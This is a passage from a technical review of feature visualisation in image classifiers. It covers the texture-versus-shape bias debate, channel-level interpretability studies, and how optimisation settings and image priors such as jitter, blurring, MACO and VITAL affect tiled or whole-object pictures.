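Scrambling also affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. In the base network with 11-pixel fields, some classes kept 91% of their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, while others kept only 5%. Zebra, brain coral and rapeseed were among the least affected classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most. If reliance on texture contributes to tiling, a zebra picture should tile more readily than a horse cart picture made from the same network with the same settings.

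Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that their networks captured an object's global shape. Even on the drawings, fields wider than 47 pixels helped little, and a square of that width covers only about 4% of the image.

They also cropped photographs repeatedly, enlarging each crop to full size, until the network no longer classified it correctly. The network with 227-pixel fields recognised smaller crops than the one with 11-pixel fields, such as a zebra's face or a patch of its stripes. So a network that can use the whole image may still need only one part of it. This is consistent with class pictures that show heads without bodies.

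### Removing one cue at a time

The sharpest challenge to the texture account comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They make three objections to the cue-conflict pictures:

- The transferred surface also contains colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches it may not depend on texture alone.
- The surface pattern covers the whole picture, including the background, while the outline appears only once. A network that combines evidence over positions therefore receives more evidence for the surface.
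- People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to attend to outlines.

The cue-conflict test shows a network images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and the texture often covers the background as well as the object. A network that averages its features over all positions may favour the texture simply because it fills more of the image. The same kind of averaging produces repeated patterns when a channel's mean activation is maximised: each extra copy of the pattern can raise the mean. The test may therefore partly measure the effect of averaging rather than a preference for texture.

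Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

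| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
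| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. The result also varies with the type of image. The same ResNet-50 design relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial photographs, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks because the smoothing and shuffling were not equally strong. With nearly the same filter settings as in the main experiment, smoothing left about 52% of the texture by the researchers' measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The researchers acknowledge that their method weakens each cue without fully removing it.

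The steep fall under the 6 by 6 shuffle also doesn't show that a network uses the arrangement of distant parts. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so most 33-pixel windows cross a boundary between tiles. Fewer than 3% of the original windows remain intact, compared with 44% under the 3 by 3 shuffle. Even BagNet-33, which ignores how patches are arranged, would lose most of the patches it relies on.

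The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues would count an eye 30 pixels wide as local shape, while Geirhos and colleagues would count a field of such eyes as texture. Both sets of results fit a network that needs intact parts but depends much less on where they are. We would expect maximising activations in such a network to produce well-formed eyes scattered over the canvas.

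### Replies from 2026 and a test of whole objects

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The usual cue-conflict score is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes instead of 16 categories, they identified the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. The ratio therefore leaves out most of their answers, which matched neither. People also often disagreed about which texture a picture contained.

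Critics of Burgert and colleagues argue that the suppression method doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The critics' benchmark has 6,000 images, with shape cues from ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, and texture cues from ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral. It measures how high the correct class ranks among all of a network's scores. On it, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost evenly balanced between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

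This result doesn't settle the question for tiled pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues chose classes that people and networks can easily recognise from one cue, so their benchmark measures whether a network can use an informative outline or surface. Birds have both, and a network that recognises hourglasses by their outline may still recognise birds by their feathers.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduces a score for how sensitive a network is to the arrangement of an object's parts, which none of the scores above measures directly. It applies this score to 86 pretrained networks. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual shape-versus-texture measure fully explained the differences between the networks' scores. A network with a weak texture bias may therefore still respond strongly to a picture of an object whose parts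 are in the wrong places.

### Matching channels to textures, parts and objects

The tests so far concern a network's final answer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined the inner layers by checking where in an image each channel (which they call a "unit") responds. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

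For each channel, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of positions exceed over the whole collection. It enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image and marks the region $M$ above that level. It then compares $M$ with the region $L$ that people have labelled with a concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

The score, called intersection over union, is the shared area divided by the total area that the two regions cover, with both areas summed over the images that have labels of the relevant kind. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two 100-pixel regions pass it if they share only 8 pixels.

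*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The counts come from people's descriptions of the image patches that most activated each channel, so they don't depend on the 0.04 threshold. They cover only channels whose descriptions other people accepted.

| Layer | Channels | Accepted | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
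|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In conv5, 59% of the accepted channels respond to objects and only 12% to textures, so a lack of object channels is unlikely to explain tiled pictures from the last convolutional layer of this network.

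The automatic scores give a different balance in the middle layers. MIT CSAIL has published a list covering each of the 384 channels in the third layer of a scene network. In it, 101 channels pass the threshold: 57 for textures, 31 for objects, 7 for parts, 3 for scenes and 3 for colours. Twenty of the 31 object channels match grass, trees or sky, which have no fixed outline, so a channel with an object label can be one that responds to a surface.

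*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies a later version of the method to VGG-16, also trained on scenes. The table counts each concept once, because several channels can match the same one.

| Layer | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

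The number of object classes nearly doubles between these two layers, while the number of parts falls slightly. The table has no texture column because this version's concept list did not include textures, so we can't conclude from it that conv5_3 has few texture channels.

The network's answers depend on some of these channels. When Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off the four conv5_3 channels most important for ski resorts, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. The four channels detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Switching off the 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

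These counts are only a rough guide to ImageNet networks, the source of most of the pictures discussed earlier. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found fewer distinct detectors in networks trained on ImageNet than in those trained on scenes. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, dispute the term "object detector". They recorded how AlexNet's channels and neurons responded to correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and also checked channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors. Even the most selective units missed many examples of their supposed object, responded to many other things, or both. A channel can respond weakly to most lamps even if 50 of the 60 images that activate it most contain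 lamps.

These results are evidence against treating a channel that matches an object as a complete detector for it, but they don't show that the channel detects texture. Network Dissection measures where a channel responds, but doesn't identify which property of the object excites it. A channel that matches aeroplanes might respond to their outline or to smooth metal against the sky.

### What a tiled picture can prove

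A network can classify by texture even if none of its units responds most strongly to a texture. Suppose each channel in the last convolutional layer responds only to a correctly formed part, such as a beak or a wheel. If the network averages each channel over all positions and adds up the results, its output doesn't depend on where the parts are. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, it would then be classifying by texture, with parts such as beaks as the texture's elements.

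A network can also classify by shape when every unit in its convolutional layer prefers a texture. Suppose the channels respond to feathers, bark and sky wherever they occur. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so it can reserve a high score for images where feathers fill a bird-shaped area with sky around it.

Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shape features in the deeper layers of real networks, although the networks did not consistently use them when classifying.

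Single units can also respond to shape. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet on 362 simple shapes that neuroscientists had used to study V4, an area of the visual cortex, and found units with shape preferences like those of V4 neurons.

What a tiled picture can prove therefore depends on what the program maximised:

| Target | What tiling establishes | What it leaves open |
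|---|---|---|
| Channel average | Many copies together give a high average | Whether one unit prefers a texture, and how the network classifies |
| One neuron, with copies inside its field | A repeated pattern can strongly excite that unit | Whether one whole object would excite it more, and how the network classifies |
| Class logit | The network can give a high score without one complete object | Which cues it uses in photographs, and what any single unit prefers |

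Of the three pictures, only the class-logit picture relates directly to the network's answer, and it shows only that repeated parts are enough for a high score. A network that uses both outline and surface might give a high score to either one alone. Comparing the logit for the tiled picture with the logit for the same motifs in other arrangements would measure how much their arrangement matters. Cue-conflict pictures, or photographs with one cue suppressed, are still needed to find out which cues the network normally uses.

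The corresponding test for a single unit is to change an object's surface while keeping its outline, then do the reverse, and record the activation each time. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with style transfer to compare how sensitive VGG-16's channels are to texture and shape. If the activation falls when the surface changes but not when the outline does, the unit responds more to texture than to shape, whether or not its optimised picture is tiled.

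## Setting the starting size, smoothing and jitter

The optimisation settings also affect the size and number of motifs. With the same network and objective, one program can fill the image with dozens of small motifs while another produces a few large ones. Much of the difference comes from the methods used to suppress fine noise, nearly all of which favour wide patterns over narrow ones.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

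Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that tuning the step size doesn't remove the fine noise that gradient ascent produces without an image prior. A long run also tends to show some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominates.

The cause is not fully understood, but Olah and colleagues think that strided convolutions and pooling play an important part. For example, a filter 3 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Away from the border, it covers each even-numbered pixel twice and each odd-numbered pixel once. If all the weights equal one and every position counts equally, the gradient is 2 at the even pixels and 1 at the odd ones. In two dimensions, the values are 4, 2 and 1, arranged like a checkerboard. Each ascent step adds some of this pattern to the canvas, whatever the filter detects.

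Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, because only the largest number in each block receives any gradient. The convolutional layers below spread the gradient out again, but unevenly.

Yosinski and colleagues suggest another cause. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters that respond to the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five that respond to the finest. For fine detail to influence the second layer as much as broad detail does, it needs larger weights there. Those weights also multiply the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, so fine patterns grow faster. The researchers call this explanation a tentative hypothesis, and it assumes that a filter's average activation is a fair summary of all its activations.

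### Total variation and blurring

Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi write it as

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{HWV^{\beta}} \sum_{u,v,k} \Big[ (x_{v,u+1,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 + (x_{v+1,u,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 \Big]^{\beta/2}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the canvas, $v$ and $u$ give a pixel's row and column, and $k$ is its colour channel. The constant $V$ is the typical size of the differences in an image. With $\beta = 1$, the standard form, their reconstructions had isolated spikes. They therefore used $\beta = 2$, which removes the spikes but blurs the picture somewhat.

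This penalty is lower for a canvas with a few large motifs than for one with many small copies of the same motif. If a pattern becomes twice as wide with the same contrast, the differences between neighbouring pixels halve, and with $\beta = 2$ the penalty falls to about a quarter. The channel objective often favours small motifs instead, because more copies fit on the canvas. The balance between the two depends on the penalty's weight.

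Yosinski and colleagues smooth the picture by blurring it every few steps. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. The table gives the results for $\sigma = 1$. The third column shows the strength at which each wave stops growing if the gradient adds one unit to it between blurs. The last column gives the total variation penalty with $\beta = 2$ for waves of equal contrast, relative to the narrowest wave.

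| Wave repeats every | Left after one blur | Final strength with repeated blurring | Total variation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 2.8 | 0.29 |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 12 | 0.08 |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 51 | 0.02 |

One blur hardly changes the two widest waves, but after repeated blurring the 32-pixel wave is about four times as strong as the 16-pixel one. A motif that repeats every 8 pixels stays faint because, apart from its average colour, it consists of waves 8 pixels wide or narrower. Real gradients don't add the same amount to every wave, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a particular picture.

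Both methods also weaken fine features that the unit does respond to, such as sharp edges. A bilateral filter, which mostly averages pixels of similar colour, preserves edges better.

Smoothing at ordinary strength doesn't prevent repetition. Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the canvas after every ascent step by finding a nearby image with low total variation. This smoothing alone gave better class pictures than several older methods, but the pictures still contained many repeated fragments.

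### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

Jitter means shifting the canvas by a random amount before each ascent step. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced it, and Mahendran and Vedaldi express it as an average over shifts. In the notation used here, the program maximises

$$E_{\tau}\big[a(\text{shift}(x, \tau))\big] - R(x)$$

where $\tau$ is a horizontal and a vertical shift, each a random whole number from 0 to $T - 1$. The program never calculates the average $E_\tau$. It draws a new shift at each step, and over many steps the effects average out.

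A fine pattern can excite a unit in one position and suppress it after a shift of a few pixels, so its contributions to the gradient tend to cancel when jitter moves the image around. For a unit that adds up pixels with fixed weights, averaging the gradient over shifts of 0 to 7 pixels completely removes a wave that repeats every 8 pixels, but leaves 64% of a 16-pixel wave and 90% of a 32-pixel wave. Jitter therefore acts much like a blur applied to the gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures for AlexNet's tree frog logit fit this account, because the structures in them are larger and crisper when jitter is used.

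They set $T$ to about a quarter of the step between neighbouring units' receptive fields. In VGG-16 this makes $T = 8$ for the class logits, $T = 4$ for the fifth group of convolutional layers, and $T = 1$ for the third group, which means the canvas doesn't move. Deeper layers therefore received more jitter, which could partly explain why the motifs in their pictures get larger with depth.

Nguyen and colleagues used much larger shifts, taking random 227 by 227 pixel windows from a 272 by 272 canvas. The pictures were crisp, but the repeated fragments remained. One likely reason is that averaging over shifts resembles averaging over positions in a channel. The picture has to excite the neuron wherever the window falls, and copies in several places can help. Large shifts may therefore encourage copies even when the objective includes only one neuron.

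With a channel objective, jitter probably affects the motifs less. Shifting the canvas by one full grid step moves every activation to the neighbouring position, so their average hardly changes. Jitter then mainly suppresses patterns that depend on how the canvas lines up with the grid, such as the checkerboards above.

Random scaling and rotation also suppress patterns that work only in one exact alignment. On a canvas 224 pixels wide, a 5-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 10 pixels, and a 5% enlargement moves it by about 6, while the centre stays still. Fine detail near the edge therefore has to tolerate larger movements than detail near the centre. A 5% change of scale alters the width of a 30-pixel motif by only 1.5 pixels, so it is unlikely to affect the motif's size much.

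### Gradient ascent in a Fourier basis

One can write any image as a sum of waves with different widths and directions, called its Fourier components. Instead of changing the pixels directly, a program can change the strength of each wave:

$$x = \sum_f s_f\, c_f\, \phi_f .$$

Here $\phi_f$ is a wave that repeats $f$ times across the canvas, $c_f$ is the coefficient that the program changes, and $s_f$ is a fixed scale. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the waves' directions. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to $1/f$, so wide waves are much stronger than narrow ones. Setting $s_f = 1/f$ therefore makes the coefficients of a typical photograph similar in size. It also makes the same change in a coefficient alter the picture more when the wave is wide.

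On a canvas 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels has $f = 7$, and one that repeats every 8 pixels has $f = 28$. If both start with equally large gradients, plain gradient ascent on the coefficients strengthens the wide pattern 16 times as fast, because the scale multiplies the coefficient's gradient and then multiplies the coefficient itself when the program rebuilds the image. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each coefficient's step by the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels the scale's effect on the gradient, so the wide pattern grows about 4 times as fast.

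The scaling leaves every picture possible, unlike methods that fix the strength of every frequency. The highest possible activation also stays the same, but the ascent may reach a different local peak. With the scaling, Olah and colleagues got pictures that looked much better and developed faster. They couldn't tell whether it led to different peaks or only reached the same ones faster, because ordinary ascent also kept improving, very slowly, with more steps. Even with all other priors switched off, the scaling seemed to reduce fine patterns.

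The article used the following settings for most of its pictures, along with a change of coordinates that removes the usual correlations between colours. The program applied the transformations in this order at every step.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.05 |
| Number of steps | 2,560 |
| Padding around the canvas | 16 pixels |
| Random shift | up to 16 pixels |
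| Random scaling | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 |
| Random rotation | a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5 |
| Second random shift | up to 8 pixels |
| Final operation | crop the padding |

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, a recent paper, visualises features of a network trained on microscope images of nerve cells and varies these settings "to control the visual granularity". It sets $s_f = 1/f^{\alpha}$ and combines four values of $\alpha$ (0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6), four amounts of jitter (4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels) and three random starts, which gives 48 pictures of a single feature.

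The researchers used Adam, so when $\alpha = 0.4$, a pattern repeating every 32 pixels should initially grow about 1.7 times as fast as one repeating every 8 pixels. When $\alpha = 1.6$, it should initially grow about 9 times as fast. The starting noise also becomes coarser as $\alpha$ increases, because the program scales the random coefficients after drawing them. The researchers did not measure the resulting motifs, so the study is better evidence that people adjust granularity deliberately than of how much these settings change it.

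### Starting small and enlarging

Another common method optimises a small canvas, enlarges the result, and continues optimising. A short script by the GitHub user fg91 starts at 56 pixels and enlarges the canvas twelve times by a factor of 1.2, with a blur setting of 5 pixels. An early pattern can therefore grow almost ninefold, since $1.2^{12} \approx 8.9$. Rounding down to whole pixels each time gives a final size of 489 pixels, or 408 if the program saves the picture just before the last enlargement.

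The table follows a motif that is 20 pixels wide when it first appears, assuming that later steps don't redraw it.

| Enlargements before the motif appears | Canvas width at that point | Later growth | Final width of the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 pixels | 8.9 times | 178 pixels |
| 3 | 97 pixels | 5.2 times | 103 pixels |
| 6 | 167 pixels | 3.0 times | 60 pixels |
| 9 | 289 pixels | 1.7 times | 35 pixels |

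A small canvas has room for only a few copies of a motif, and every enlargement spreads the same copies over more pixels. Optimisation then resumes from these enlarged shapes instead of from noise. A unit that tolerates a 20% change in size still responds to them, so the gradient tends to strengthen them. The enlargement also turns fine noise into broader blobs, and blurring removes some of the remaining detail.

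After four enlargements, a motif is about twice its original width. If the unit no longer responds well at that size, the gradient will favour new, smaller motifs inside the old ones or in their place. More steps at each size let the program redraw more of the picture. The result can then contain large shapes from early rounds filled with small motifs from later ones.

Such pictures can contain motifs far wider than a unit's receptive field. A unit in conv3_3 of VGG-16 has a receptive field 40 pixels wide, but a motif that fills this field on the first canvas could be about 357 pixels wide at the final size. Each unit in that layer then responds only to pieces of the motif.

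### Drawing one blurred object first

Nguyen and colleagues combined smoothing and enlarging to reduce the number of copies. They had found in preliminary experiments that very heavy smoothing often produced a single but blurred object in the centre of the canvas, so they began with such an object and sharpened it gradually, changing the centre pixels more often than those near the edges. They called this centre-biased regularisation.

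The main part of the procedure has three phases of 150 steps each. After every ascent step, the program finds a smoothed version of the picture. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how close this version must stay to the unsmoothed picture, so a low value allows heavy smoothing.

| Phase | Canvas width | $\lambda$ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 pixels | 0.001 | 11 |
| 2 | 272 pixels | 0.08 | 6 |
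| 3 | 327 pixels | 2 | 1 |

The canvas grows by 20% between phases, but the network always receives a window 227 pixels wide. The program chooses these windows at random near the centre, so the outer pixels get fewer updates. By the time the smoothing is weak enough for new fragments to form, the steps are also much smaller, so the ascent is more likely to refine the existing object than to start another.

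Two short phases then sharpen the result. The program keeps only the central 127 by 127 pixels of the gradient, or 31% of its area. It runs 30 steps at the centre of the picture, then 10 steps with windows from anywhere on the canvas to make the edges about as sharp as the centre.

Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye that the pictures had far fewer duplicated fragments. For example, a milk can appeared as one centred object. They used the same logit and network as for their other class pictures, so the optimisation procedure must have caused the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that the number of copies depends on more than the unit.

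The method doesn't guarantee a single object, however, and it assumes that the picture should have one object in the centre. This suits many class logits, because ImageNet photographs often look like that, but it would be misleading for a channel that responds to gravel or to a crowd. A single object in the resulting picture shows that one object can excite the target strongly, but not that it excites the target more than several would. The procedure also discourages detail away from the centre, which is why the milk can had no setting around it.

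### One unit at several scales

Yosinski and colleagues compared settings directly for AlexNet's gorilla logit. They tried 300 random combinations and chose four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. One combination blurred the canvas every four steps and tended to produce broad patterns. Another used no blur, but shrank all pixel values by 30% at each step and set the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero, which produced much finer patterns. Because the researchers picked the four for their variety, the pictures show what range is possible but not how much a typical change of settings matters.

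The person making the picture therefore partly sets the motif's scale, often unintentionally, by accepting a program's default blur or starting size. The network also has a large effect on scale. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised class logits in three networks with nearly the same settings, VGG-16 produced much larger objects than AlexNet or the similar VGG-M. They suggest that this may be because VGG-16 is better at representing the fine detail of large objects.

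## Using real images or generators to get whole objects

Smoothing, jitter and a small starting canvas can enlarge a motif, but they contain no information about what an object looks like. Other methods take that information from real photographs, and they produce whole objects more often. If the result is a complete dog, though, its shape may come from the photographs instead of the network under study. The methods differ greatly in how much they take from real images:

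| Method | What real images contribute to the picture |
|---|---|
| Starting from an average photograph | Colours and a blurred layout |
| Searching inside an image generator | All that the generator has learned about photographs |
| Fixing frequency strengths (MACO) | One set of average strengths, the same for every picture |
| Matching activations (VITAL) | Typical activations for the chosen class or channel |
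| Guiding a diffusion model | All that the diffusion model has learned about photographs |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | Nothing beyond the classifier's own training, if the run starts from noise |

### Starting from an average of similar photographs

Nguyen and colleagues started each picture of a class from an average of similar photographs. To find similar photographs, they ran about 1,300 training photographs of the class through their AlexNet variant and recorded the 4,096 activations of its second fully connected layer. They reduced each photograph's activations to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar photographs lie close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started gradient ascent from that average. Starting from a single photograph, or from an average of 50, 100 or 200, worked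 less well.

An average of 15 photographs is blurry but still has colours and a rough layout. The average for milk cans had a blurry brown surface, and the ascent turned this average into a can standing on a table. Without the average, the same optimisation settings produced a can with no surroundings. The photographs therefore supplied at least the outline of the setting.

The object itself seems to come more from the network than from the starting image. The milk can and a cheeseburger came out smaller than the outlines in their starting images. When runs for the bell pepper logit started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, they ended with a whole one. Maximising the ostrich logit produced ostriches even when the starting image was the average of a cluster of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

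Nguyen and colleagues also started runs from blends of two photographs of different types. The result usually resembled one type or the other rather than a mixture. They suggest but do not establish that an average may contain faint copies of its source photographs and that the ascent recovers one or several of them. If so, the photographs supply more than a colour scheme.

### Searching inside an image generator

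In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. The generator was a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. It had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, the same AlexNet variant. Its training rewarded pictures that were close to the original photograph, produced similar activations, and fooled a second network that tried to tell them from real photographs.

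The program then searches for the code whose picture most excites the target neuron:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big( h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

Here $G(y)$ is the picture the generator makes from code $y$, $h$ is the neuron's activation, and the last term is a mild penalty on large codes. The gradient passes back through the target network to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

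Whether fragments repeated depended largely on the kind of code the generator worked from. Codes from convolutional layers typically gave highly repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave much more coherent objects. The researchers explain that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the search has to adjust every area separately, and nothing sets whether the whole picture contains one robin or four. A number in a fully connected code can affect the whole picture.

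The network under study was the same in both parts of this comparison, so the change from fragments to objects came from the generator and its code. When a logit gives high scores to both kinds of picture, the generator determines which kind the optimisation produces.

The researchers tested how far their pictures reflected the network. They trained three CaffeNets, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the copies, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator for all the neurons. Neurons trained on ordinary classes often gave coherent objects, and those trained on altered classes gave cut-up, miscoloured or blurred ones.

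The generator can therefore draw a cut-up object when one activates the neuron more strongly than a whole object does. But the first network was trained to distinguish whole objects from cut-up ones of the same class, and this training favoured learning how parts are arranged. Ordinary ImageNet training has no such pairs. If a neuron responds about equally to both arrangements, the generator may produce the whole object by default.

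Some class pictures remained blobs of texture, particularly for dogs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues suspected that few of the training photographs for these classes showed the whole object in a standard view. Only 2% of the school bus photographs did, and 3% of those for tabby cats, compared with 49% for bramblings (a kind of finch). They took five such classes, moved the standard views into classes of their own, and trained a new network. The pictures for the new classes showed entire buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The pictures for the remaining photographs looked much the same as before. This is good evidence that the training photographs influence whether a class picture shows a whole object, although the split again made whole shapes more useful for the network to learn.

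The method is less suitable for comparing networks. With the generator based on CaffeNet, pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. A ResNet may therefore give fragmented pictures only because the generator suits it badly. The researchers also suggest that gradients may pass less well through deeper networks.

### Keeping natural frequencies with MACO

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues object that one cannot separate a trained generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Their method, MACO, takes only one set of averages from real images.

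Like the Fourier method described earlier, MACO builds the canvas from waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and changes only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; E_{\tau}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad r = E_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

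Here, $\mathcal{F}$ splits an image into waves and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ puts them back together. The magnitudes are $r$, the phases are $\varphi$, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The magnitudes are fixed because Fourier pictures for a vision transformer had far more fine detail than photographs do.

The magnitudes are the same for every class and contain no outline of any object. Random phases with these magnitudes give a cloudy pattern. A recognisable shark must therefore come from the phases, which depend only on the starting values and the network's gradients. Of the methods that use real images during optimisation, this one gives the strongest reason to think that the object comes from the network.

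Fixing the magnitudes also prevents exact tiling. A pattern that repeats every 56 pixels across a canvas 224 pixels wide can contain only waves that fit across the canvas 4, 8, 12 times and so on. Natural magnitudes also require waves that fit once, twice, three times and so on, so the pattern can't repeat exactly. The canvas can still contain many similar eyes at irregular distances, each a little different.

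The random crops may even encourage such copies, for the same reason large random shifts may. Each crop covers about a quarter of the canvas on average, and the program enlarges it before passing it to the network. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that optimised pictures often contain repeated patterns. They add a transparency map, which averages gradient size over the run and fades areas where it was small. This hides unimportant areas but doesn't change the optimisation, and a copy with large gradients stays visible.

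Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, scored better than the Fourier method on class pictures from three networks. For example, MobileNet correctly classified 93% of the MACO pictures made from a ResNet, compared with 36% of the Fourier pictures. In a test with 174 people, MACO also helped them predict a network's responses more than the Fourier method did.

In one test on a transformer, the full method gave an average logit of 5.1. Removing the crops and noise raised the logit to 11.7 but made the pictures less like real photographs by both of the researchers' measures. A realistic picture of a whole object is therefore not necessarily what excites the target most.

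Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. For ResNet-50, the picture led to the original prediction in 92% of cases. For an ordinary vision transformer, the figure was 11%, but it rose to 99% when they used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The choice of what to visualise can therefore matter more than the image prior.

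### Matching activations to photographs with VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the canvas until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, instead of making an activation as large as possible. This deals with repetition directly, because if a channel responds strongly at two positions in a typical reference image, a canvas on which it responds strongly at thirty is a poor match.

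The references for a class picture are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner channel, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

#### The sort-matching step

The calculation treats each channel separately. The program sorts the activations from each reference image from lowest to highest. It then averages them rank by rank, which gives a list of targets $t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_P$, where $P$ is the number of positions in the channel. It also ranks the activations from the canvas, and compares each one with the target of the same rank:

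$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \big(z_i - t_{\rho(i)}\big)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the canvas activation at position $i$ and $\rho(i)$ is its rank. The program averages this loss over channels, sums it over layers, and adds small penalties for total variation and extreme pixel values.

Take a channel with four positions that responds to birds' heads. Suppose the references give the targets 0, 0, 1 and 10, so they typically contain one head, while the canvas has the beginnings of two:

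| Position | Activation on the canvas | Rank | Target | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Down |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 10 | Up |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | Down |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Down |

The loss is $(9 + 1 + 49 + 1)/4 = 15$, and most of it comes from the second head at position 3. Gradient descent on this loss strengthens one head and removes the other, whereas the channel objective would strengthen both to raise the average.

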